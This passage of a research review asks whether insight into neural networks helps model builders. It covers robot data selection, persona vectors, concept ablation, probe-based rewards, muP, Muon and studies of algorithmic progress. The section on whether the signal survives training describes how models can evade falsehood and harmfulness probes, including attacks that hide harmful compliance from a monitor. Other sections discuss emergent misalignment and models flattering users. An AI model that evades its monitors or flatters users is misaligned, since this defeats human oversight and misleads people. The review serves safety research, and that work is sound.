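Experiments with real hardware show why. In one, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid, and the rest showed it being picked up. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which the robot could not see, and sliding failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the retrained robot succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of its attempts. The variant with a quality score did badly here because it treated the more varied pick-up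 demonstrations as poor. In another task, the robot pulled a book out sideways even when a second book lay on top, because sideways pulls had mostly appeared in front of a white background. CUPID raised the success rate from 44 to 84 percent in tests of 25 attempts each.

Someone who watched the robot slide the bin and fail might have removed the sliding demonstrations without any calculation, but the white background would have been harder to spot. Calculating the influences takes about as much computation as training the network, but a selection made with a small network also improved a much larger general-purpose robot model.

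CUPID uses the trained weights to make a more informed choice of data, but it doesn't show what any of the weights represent. Agia and colleagues didn't need to know how the network encodes a bin or a bookshelf. The method fits the moderate claim that builders need only the training recipe.

### A direction for a character trait

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as malice, flattery or a tendency to invent facts. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can extract one from only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model turns the description into instructions that ask for the trait or its opposite, along with questions that might bring it out. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of instruction. Blank and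 colleagues computed their vectors for animals in much the same way.

Subtracting this vector from a model's activations suppresses the trait in a finished model. For a builder, the more interesting uses come earlier. One is to check training data before anyone trains on it. For each prompt, the program compares the answer in the data with the answer the model would have written itself:

$$\Delta = \big(h(\text{prompt, answer in the data}) - h(\text{prompt, model's own answer})\big)\cdot v ,$$

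where $h$ is the average activation over an answer and $v$ is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. If $\Delta$ is large, training on that answer will probably strengthen the trait. In real conversation data, Chen and colleagues found that the method flagged examples that another language model, asked to look for the trait, had missed. Answers to vague questions, for instance, tended to make a model invent facts. The main cost is that the model has to write its own answer to every prompt.

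In the second use, the builder keeps fine-tuning from making a model flatter its users by adding the flattery vector to the activations during training and removing it afterwards. Suppose a model's flattery is a single number, its weight plus whatever the builder adds, and the training data has a flattery of 3. Ordinary training moves the weight from 0 to 3. If the builder adds 3 throughout training, the model already fits the data, so the weight stays at 0 and the flattery disappears when the builder stops adding it. If the builder adds only 2, the weight rises to 1. Blank and colleagues' account of subliminal learning helps explain why this could work in a real network. Their student models acquired a preference because learning a vector made the training data easier to predict, and learning a vector that is already present improves prediction less.

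Chen and colleagues tested this on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using data designed to instil each trait. Adding the vector during training limited the traits and did less damage to general knowledge than subtracting it from the finished model. The method helps the model keep its existing abilities while avoiding a trait, but doesn't give it new ones.

### Hiding a concept during fine-tuning

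In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues took a different approach, concept ablation fine-tuning. It was aimed mainly at emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow data, such as code with security flaws, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The usual remedy is to add training examples of the intended behaviour, but developers don't always have them.

The researchers first looked for directions in the model's activations that might stand for unwanted concepts. One of their tools was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. They judged what each direction stood for by looking at the texts that activated it most. They removed the chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning. Afterwards, they used the model without removing any directions.

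Suppose a model has two weights, the first for a reliable clue and the second for a misleading one. Both clues equal 1 in every training example, and the label is always 2. Training moves the weights from (0,0) to (1,1), so the model relies on both clues equally. Setting the misleading clue to 0 during training keeps the second weight at 0, and the weights end at (2,0). On a new input with only the misleading clue, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

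Casademunt and colleagues reported that their method reduced misaligned answers tenfold without changing the training data or worsening performance on the task the data taught. The method depends on reading the encoding more than any other method here, because someone has to recognize a direction as unwanted before removing it. Its weakness is that the model can still learn to use an unwanted concept if the concept lies partly in directions that nobody recognized.

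### Activations as a reward

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can easily check the answers. A long factual answer may contain dozens of claims, and checking them means searching the web. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of that checking with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. The researchers all work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the results below are the company's own. Goodfire's essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* compares ordinary training to letting a tree grow wild and the company's aim to bonsai. The essay describes a hope and reports no measurements of training.

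The experiment used Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. One probe learned to find claims in the text and another to estimate whether a claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes then estimated whether the retraction or correction was good. The reward was their estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

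Prasad and colleagues report a 58 percent reduction in false claims, measured with the alarms switched on and the best of 32 attempts at each correction. This figure has three parts:

- Training alone accounted for 10 percentage points. The trained model made that many fewer false claims even without alarms.
- Inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it accounted for 35 points, because the model was more careful in the text that followed.
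- The corrections and retractions themselves accounted for 13 points.

The untrained Gemma, with the same alarms and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of about 31 percent, so more than half of the headline reduction does not require reinforcement learning. The alarms caught 56 percent of the false claims, and the trained model properly fixed or retracted 58 percent of those, or about a third of all false claims.

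The cost saving is easier to attribute to the probes. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. The actual saving is slightly smaller, because Gemini also had to label the data used to train the probes.

Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's own ratings. They had the untrained model write 256 corrections for each false claim, then chose the best one using either the probes or Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10. The corrections chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations contain information about which correction is better that can't be obtained by asking the model. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on Gemini's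 labels and Gemma rated the corrections without that training.

The model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average after training, against 63.6 before, so it did not become more accurate by saying less. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so a systematic mistake by Gemini could affect both. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

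### Whether the signal survives training

A probe for falsehood is useful both for training a model and for monitoring it after release, but many researchers object to using the same probe for both. A model rewarded for low readings on the probe may learn to produce low readings instead of telling the truth. The builder would then have neither a more truthful model nor a reliable way to detect falsehoods.

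Luke Bailey and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that activations can change in this way. An attacker could often cut the share of harmful requests that a probe detected from 100 percent to 0, while the model still complied with 90 percent of them. But hiding the activations from the probe made a model worse at a harder task, writing database queries. These attacks deliberately searched for ways around the probe. Ordinary training doesn't, but it will still produce a model that evades the probe if that is the easiest way to raise the reward.

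Prasad and colleagues have a partial answer. During training, their reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model couldn't increase its reward just by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that the frozen copy misjudged, but Gemini's grades improved along with the reward, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale. When the researchers later ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, the probes chose corrections just as well as before. The researchers also never used the alarm probes as a reward.

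The test ran for only 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the result. A frozen copy also becomes less suitable as the trained model moves further from it. Persona vectors and concept ablation carry a different form of the risk. Both act on particular directions rather than rewarding a low reading, so a model could in principle learn the same trait through another direction. The safest course is probably to keep some probes out of training and use them only as a check.

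### A comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Most of these experiments compare a new method with a few alternatives on tasks that its inventors chose. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a broader test, *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of several layers in two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and tried to make the models include each concept in their answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer a separate score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any 0 makes the overall score 0.

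They also tested detection, which is how often a method scores a passage that contains the concept higher than one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 92.9 |
| LoReFT (trains a small change to the activations) | 0.741 | |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | |
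| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for both tasks) | 0.543 | 93.8 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 94.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 69.5 |
| Counting words, without a neural network | | 91.4 |

In AxBench, prompting worked best, and its lead was larger in the bigger model. Persona vectors are a form of difference in means, which steered poorly. This doesn't directly contradict the work on training with persona vectors, because AxBench steers models that are already trained, and most of its concepts are narrower than a character trait. But it does show that finding a direction for a concept isn't enough to control a model well.

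Detection matters more for choosing data and giving rewards, and the simplest internal methods detected concepts slightly better than prompting did. But counting words worked nearly as well. A language model wrote the test passages, and passages about a concept may contain words that make it easy to identify. Harder passages might show the differences between the methods more clearly.

Wu and colleagues list LoReFT with the fine-tuning methods, but Orgad and colleagues credit findings from interpretability for the idea of fine-tuning representations instead of weights. LoReFT scored higher on this test than LoRA, the most common parameter-efficient form of fine-tuning. So some of the credit for fine-tuning's good results belongs to research on model internals, even though using LoReFT doesn't require interpreting the directions it learns.

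Part of the sparse autoencoders' poor score came from how people had labelled their directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled them using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They matched directions to tags, such as baseball, by checking which directions were active in which posts, and kept the best 50 matches. On several Stack Exchange topics, steering with these directions scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

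This is a real improvement, but the comparison is uneven. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, which were often more awkward, and prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones. Prompting outperformed the autoencoders throughout. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

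### Ability or control

Outside robotics, almost all the gains are in controlling which behaviour a model learns. Gemma's scores on ten standard tests hardly changed after training on feature rewards. Its mathematics score went from 23.3 to 23.0 percent, and the largest change was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 percent on a test of general knowledge. Persona vectors and concept ablation are both meant to let a model learn a task without also learning unintended behaviour.

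CUPID comes closest to a gain in ability, since its robots completed tasks they had failed before. In the experiments with the bin and the books, the data already contained a method that worked, and the selection of demonstrations determined which method the robot learned. The knot-tying task is harder to describe that way, because removing clumsy demonstrations and choosing better new ones raised the success rate by 38 percent on average, apparently by making the robot more precise. Even so, the robot gained skill at one task, and CUPID doesn't require knowing how the network stores that skill.

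Ability and control aren't sharply distinct, because a model that invents fewer facts is more useful, and a user might reasonably call it more capable. But the distinction matters for the claim about building. When training data fit two behaviours equally well, adding more of the same data won't favour the intended one, and a builder may not have examples that distinguish them. The builder can then use a direction in the activations to favour the intended behaviour. None of these experiments shows a builder using such directions to train a language model with greater general ability than ordinary training would produce from the same resources.

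## Understanding the training process instead of the encoding

Builders can plot a network's activations and gradients to see whether learning has stalled, and they can also work out how the sizes of these quantities change as the network grows. This suggests a position between the claim that builders need only the recipe and the hope that reading the weights will help them. On this view, the useful thing to understand is how training behaves. If that is right, theory should have led to better recipes, or to the same recipes more efficiently than trial and error.

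### Keeping the signal the same size

Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs and random weights, all of about size 1. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, not 100. If every layer has 100 such units, the signal grows tenfold per layer, or ten billion times over ten layers. With weights of size 0.1, it stays at about 1. With weights of size 0.05, it halves at every layer, leaving about a millionth after 20 layers. The gradient travels back through the same weights, so it grows or shrinks in much the same way, and the early layers either change wildly or hardly learn.

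This calculation shows that it is better to draw the starting weights with a variance of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the unit. Simon and colleagues trace the rule to a 1998 paper by Yann LeCun and others. Units with the ReLU nonlinearity set about half of all sums to zero, which halves the average square, so their weights should have a variance of $2/n$ instead. With a variance of $1/n$, the signal in a 30-layer ReLU network would shrink by a factor of $2^{15}$, or about 33,000. Builders can work all this out before training, whatever the network is going to learn.

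Much of the explanation for residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, came after their invention. In a plain network with one unit per layer, the gradient is multiplied by some factor at each layer. Over 50 layers, a factor of 0.9 leaves half a percent of the gradient, while a factor of 1.1 makes it 117 times larger. In a residual network, the factor is 1 plus a contribution from the layer. If that contribution is always between −0.02 and 0.02, the gradient ends up between 0.36 and 2.7 times its original size.

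Kaiming He and colleagues published residual networks for images in 2016, but most of the work that Simon and colleagues cite on extremely deep residual networks is from 2023 or later. That work is about how much to shrink each layer's contribution as the number of layers grows. Dividing by the number of layers makes the signal change smoothly with depth, while dividing by the square root of that number makes it wander randomly. Transformers built in these two ways learn qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues don't yet know which case is more important to study. Teney and colleagues found that residual connections also make a network's functions simpler, so signal size probably doesn't fully explain the effect of these connections.

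### Why the best learning rate changes with width

Even with good starting weights, a network's training updates can be too large or too small. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained versions of a small image classifier with 256 to 8,192 units per layer. The best learning rate varied by roughly a factor of ten across these widths, and the widest network performed very badly at the rate that was best for the narrowest. This is a serious problem for large language models, because developers can't afford to try several learning rates at full size.

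The best learning rate changes with width because weight changes add up differently from random weights. Most language models are trained with the Adam optimizer or its variant AdamW, which moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step, regardless of the gradient's size. Since these changes are all calculated to push a unit's output in a particular direction, their effects tend to add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the inputs have size 1 and the learning rate is 0.001. At a width of 256, one step can change a unit's sum by up to 256 × 0.001 = 0.256. At a width of 4,096, the limit is 4.096, 16 times as much. To keep it at 0.256, the builder has to divide the learning rate by 16, to 0.0000625.

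Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would cause another problem. The first layer of a language model, the embedding, looks up a stored list of numbers for each token. It doesn't add anything up across the width, so its learning rate should stay the same. If the builder lowers that rate too, the embedding of a very wide model hardly learns.

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, therefore has a separate rule for each kind of layer. For Adam, going from a width of 256 to 4,096 requires these changes:

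| Layer | Size of the starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Divided by 4 | Divided by 16 |
| Output layer | Divided by 16 | Divided by 16 |

The starting weights of the hidden layers shrink only by $\sqrt{16} = 4$ because they are random, so their effects mostly cancel. μP also divides attention scores by the length of the query and key lists instead of the square root of that length, because queries and keys become correlated during training.

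Builders who follow these rules can tune a narrow model and copy the settings to a wide one. Yang and colleagues found that this works for the learning rate, its schedule and several other settings. It doesn't work well for settings that mainly prevent overfitting, because those also depend on the amount of data.

### From 40 million to 6.7 billion weights

In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with about 40 million weights and a width of 256, then used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The tuning took 7 percent as much computation as training the large model. The large model's prediction error was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model of the same size trained with GPT-3's original settings. On a set of language tests, the large model did about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights.

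Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was flawed. The 2.03 model used a different form of attention by mistake, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic because its training kept breaking down. So the transferred settings may not explain all of the difference. In another test, settings from a model with 13 million weights lowered the error of BERT-large, which has 350 million, from 1.731 to 1.683. When the researchers copied settings between these models without μP, training failed.

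Transfer is useful only if the small model is wide enough to have the same best learning rate as the large one but still has a worse error, since otherwise nobody would need the large model. The best rate evidently settles at a much smaller width than the error does, and in *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues could not explain why. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof of transfer covers only linear networks.

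Model developers adopted μP anyway. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) list several open language models that used variants of it. They also note that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest the model used μP.

### What later tests found

Kosson and colleagues also found that the usual explanation of μP holds only at the start of training. μP assumes that a step's effects on a unit's inputs keep adding up. But each step in their experiments averaged over about a million tokens, far more than the width of the network. Much of a step's effect on one token therefore came from the other tokens, and those effects partly canceled. Soon, narrow and wide networks needed steps of the same size relative to their weights, whereas μP makes the steps of wide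 networks smaller.

Transfer still works because of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Eventually this shrinking balances the growth from training, and the size of a step relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. If a builder divides $\eta$ by 16 and multiplies $\lambda$ by 16, the product doesn't change, so only the early steps are smaller. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP's main effect is to keep these early steps small. They could often replace it with a different warmup, the phase in which builders gradually raise the learning rate, though this sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high rates.

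*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) examines which part of μP matters most. Kalra and Barkeshli identified four differences between μP and the standard rules and tested all 16 combinations on models with up to about a billion weights. Raising the embedding's learning rate was enough to make the standard rules work about as well as μP. This supports Yang and colleagues' earlier warning that embeddings could learn too slowly. Kalra and Barkeshli used a single dataset and ran each configuration once, so some of the differences they measured could be due to chance.

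Tests at larger scale have been less favourable. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. They compared settings transferred from a model with 2 billion weights to a formula fitted to the best learning rates of four small models:

$$\eta^* = 38.46\, N^{-0.222} D^{-0.351},$$

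where $N$ is the size of the model and $D$ is the amount of training data. By this formula, doubling the data lowers the best rate by about 22 percent. The models that used the formula did better on knowledge tests in English and Chinese. However, Zhou and colleagues had extended μP with rules for depth, weight decay and length of training, so the fault may lie in one of these extensions and not in the rule for width.

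Transfer can also work without giving the best model. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), μP kept the best learning rate more stable across sizes from 10 million to 500 million weights, but default settings gave a lower error at every size. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports better results from combining μP with a separate rule for the length of training. New architectures may need new derivations, such as the one Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) give in *GQA-μP* for a memory-saving form of attention.

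μP is therefore good evidence that theory can improve a recipe, but mixed evidence that the theory was correct. It identified a real problem and gave builders rules that often worked, and later measurements changed the explanation. Zhou and colleagues' formula shows that builders can also solve the problem by fitting a curve to small training runs. Neither approach requires knowing how the network encodes anything.

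### Muon

Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a harder case to judge. Like many optimizers, it keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately, but Muon treats the weights between two layers as a matrix. Suppose the momentum for four weights is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95 \\ 4.95 & 5.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

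This matrix has a strong component, of strength 10, that acts when both inputs rise together, and a weak one, of strength 0.1, that acts when one rises as the other falls. AdamW would change all four weights by about the same amount, which affects only the strong component. Muon gives every component a strength of 1, which turns $M$ into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the network learns from both patterns equally. In practice, a fast approximation does this without calculating the components one by one.

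Muon set speed records for training small networks. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) cites a report that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW for language models with billions of weights. Simon and colleagues count it among the optimizers motivated by theory. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) partly disagrees, arguing that much of the design of Muon and its predecessors came from engineering intuition and benchmark tests, before there was a theory.

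Both accounts can be true if researchers got the idea of treating the weights as a matrix from mathematics and worked out the details through experiments. At least one important detail, the order of two steps, seems to have come from experiments. An older method equalized the components of each gradient and then averaged the results, while Muon averages first. According to *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026), Muon's order works much better for language models. A plausible reason is that equalizing strengthens noise along with weak patterns unless averaging has already removed the noise. The paper also notes that existing theory shows no benefit from heavy momentum in Muon, although Muon performs worse in practice without momentum.

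Theorists have since proved that Muon converges under various conditions, as *MuonAll* (2025) describes, but these proofs don't establish when to use it. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) argues that Muon's advantage is usually greatest early in training, and its experiments suggest switching to AdamW later. If this holds for large models, theory developed after Muon's invention would have a practical benefit.

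### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of their proposed theory of training, learning mechanics. They offer five lines of evidence:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. In networks without nonlinearities, researchers can sometimes calculate the whole course of training, and find that the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first.
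- Very large networks can be simpler to analyse than small ones. In the limit of infinite width, the scale of the output weights determines whether the hidden activations stay nearly fixed or adapt to the data. μP keeps them adapting.
- Some measurements follow simple laws, such as scaling laws.
- Researchers can separate the effects of different settings. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step often leaves the course of training almost unchanged.
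- Different networks often behave alike, although the degree of similarity depends on how one measures it.

Another of these laws concerns sharpness, the curvature of the error around the current weights. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and an error of $\frac{1}{2}sw^2$, where $s$ is the sharpness. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta s$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, a sharpness of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so $w$ shrinks towards the minimum. A sharpness of 21 gives −1.1, so $w$ swings further away at every step. The limit for stable training is $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks on the whole dataset at each step, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. They have since explained why it stops rising, but have only partly explained why it rises.

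Simon and colleagues concede that theory still plays little part in daily practice and that it remains "fundamentally unclear" why some optimizers work better than others. Scaling laws may be the most useful item on their list, but nobody can yet predict the exponents for realistic networks from theory.

Simon and colleagues also answer several arguments that a theory is impossible or unimportant. They respond to the objection that people have tried for decades by arguing that today's large networks are recent, that experiments are now quick and cheap, and that other sciences took just as long. This makes a theory more plausible but doesn't show that one will be found. They respond to the objection that language models are too complicated by arguing that a theory of one part of training can be useful without a theory of the whole model. μP supports this argument because its rules helped model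 builders even though the explanation for them was incomplete.

Other sceptics say that only a model's high-level behaviour matters, or that what researchers really need is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues think that researchers should study networks at several levels, and that a theory of training has to include the structure of the data. Some people expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues think human scientists working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs, and that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems. Their forecast is uncertain, but their point about oversight doesn't depend on who finds the theory.

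Simon and colleagues think learning mechanics could also help interpretability. Interpretability researchers often assume that concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations, and that a circuit occupies only a few parts of the network. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. This matters to builders because persona vectors and concept ablation both rely on concept directions. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific mechanisms to explain, such as induction heads, whose formation Muşat and colleagues analysed. Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. To find out whether training had made a model more likely to flatter its users, a builder would still have to test the model's behaviour or look for the trait in its activations.

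## How typical the successes are

The published successes don't show how often insight into networks helps, so we need evidence that wasn't selected for its outcome. Several studies estimate how much of the improvement across many language models came from computation, data and design. Another examines which research people in the field cite and use.

### Dividing up the progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which methods improve steadily with time:

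$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)} .$$

As before, $L$ is the prediction error, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ a reference year. If a newer model has a lower error than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the fit attributes the difference to $a$ and $b$, the rates at which builders learned to use weights and data better.

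By this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Better methods from 2014 to 2023 would then have had the same effect as using 22,000 times more computation, but the computation builders used grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues credited 60 to 95 percent of the gains to scale and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. Of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, for example, they attributed 57 percent to more weights, 36 percent to more data and only 7 percent to better use of either.

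These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The fit can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Anson Ho has also conceded, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the study assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. His later guess, which includes the training that follows pre-training (the long first stage), is faster, at a tenfold saving per year with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He adds that this guess might change from day to day.

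Agreement between estimates isn't much reassurance either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all imply a halving every 6 to 8 months. It argues that two are misleading about training, for different reasons, and that the third concerns the cost of running models, which fell mostly because of distillation.

### Two changes that grew with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time, such as the nonlinearity, the optimizer or the way the network represents token positions, with an older version. Then they measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same error. For most components, the older version required less than twice as much computation.

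The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs (earlier recurrent networks) to transformers, gives a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. A plausible reason is that several components fix the same problem, so each one helps less when another is already in place.

A factor of 7.9 is nowhere near 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by scale. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the switch to an early style of transformer was worth a factor of 352. The other large gain came from training on more data relative to the number of weights, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended with Chinchilla. Everything else together was worth 2.6:

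$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400 .$$

The unrounded total is 3,360. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues measure shares on a logarithmic scale. The two changes that depend on scale account for $\ln(352 \times 3.7)/\ln(3{,}360)$, or 88 percent, of the total on that scale.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights. Epoch AI objects in its essay that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the broad picture is right, though, much of what looked like steady invention was a small number of inventions whose benefits grew with training budgets. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider transformers that use only part of their weights for each token, trained on ever larger budgets. These models improve by about 63 percent a year relative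 to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

### Better text or better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of better datasets, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't do. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of the two. Errors on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest compute budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching to the newer model recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

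Patel and Han describe the gains from the recipe and the text as mostly independent, because the sum of a score for each explains 88 percent of the variation in results. But the gains seem to overlap somewhat. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is far less than the 44 times that results from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7.

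The largest of these runs used $10^{19}$ operations, and training Chinchilla took about 60,000 times as many. Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less from careful filtering because they have more room for junk. The benchmarks also favour some kinds of text. Models trained on the Pile, which adds computer code, patents and legal opinions to ordinary web pages, scored worse than those trained on the older and much smaller collection from 2019.

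Beren Millidge had already argued for the importance of data. According to Epoch AI's essay, his evidence includes the shift from raw web pages to processed and often synthetic text, and the effort companies put into getting it. But in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) also thought algorithms were beginning to contribute more than they had from 2022 to 2024, and gave reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's changes to attention and Muon as examples.

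The improvements in data needed little knowledge of what goes on inside a network. UltraFineWeb, the newest collection in Patel and Han's comparison, was built using a classifier trained to predict which text would raise a model's performance, and this required only measurements of finished models.

### The strongest models and the efficient ones

The relative importance of the causes also depends on which models one considers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training computation, release period and developer. Ten times more computation raised the log odds of a right answer by 0.79, which would lift a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

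Computation explained 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance. GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period, had used nearly 5,000 times as much computation as the top model at the start, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. By contrast, advances shared across the field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

Across all 809 models, computation explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Depending on the sample, between 32 and 47 percent remained unexplained after accounting for computation, period and developer. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest fine-tuning, specialization and experimentation as reasons. A builder's insight could also contribute, but the method cannot isolate its effect.

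Some of the efficiency comes from other, larger models. Microsoft's models came out 60.5 times as efficient as those of small developers. But Mertens and colleagues calculate computation from a model's own weights and tokens, so if a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, their figure leaves out the large model's computation. In its essay, Epoch AI warns of this problem in general and cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can do.

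### What the percentages can't show

All these studies record what changed but not how anyone came up with the change. If one researcher designed a layer after studying induction heads and another found the same layer by luck, the studies would count both as the same architectural gain.

The shares also don't show when one cause makes another possible. Suppose a change to the starting weights prevents training from breaking down, so that a company can use 100 times more computation. A statistical study would attribute the whole improvement to computation, though it would not have happened without the change. Patel and Han think that making more computation usable was the main contribution of work on model design. Gundlach and colleagues likewise note that some components that saved little computation made training much more reliable. So a share of 80 or 90 percent for computation doesn't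 mean that insight contributed only the remainder. In the cases of this kind with a known history, such as the rules for starting weights, the insight was about how signals grow or shrink during training, not about stored knowledge.

The studies also mostly cover pre-training. Methods that use a model's activations to choose rewards or to block an unwanted trait are applied after pre-training, so their effects would hardly show up in these studies.

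### Citations and a survey

In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues examined whether insight into networks influences other research in natural language processing, the field that includes language models. They defined interpretability and analysis as any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how models behave or what happens inside them. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, starting with papers from the field's two leading conferences from 2018 to 2023 and adding every paper that those cited or that cited them.

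By these measures, interpretability research is influential. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1 percent chance of being cited more than a random paper on machine translation. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61 percent of whom did not work on interpretability. Of the 138, 133 considered interpretability important, and most agreed that without it, the field's progress from 2019 to 2024 would have been slower but not impossible. While 72 percent called it very important for work on bias and 63 percent for work on reasoning, 31 percent said it was not important for engineering large language models, the highest such share among the five subjects in the survey. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, gave it less credit for progress than others did.

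PhD students made up 41 percent of the survey's respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher. The people who build the strongest commercial models may see things differently, in either direction.

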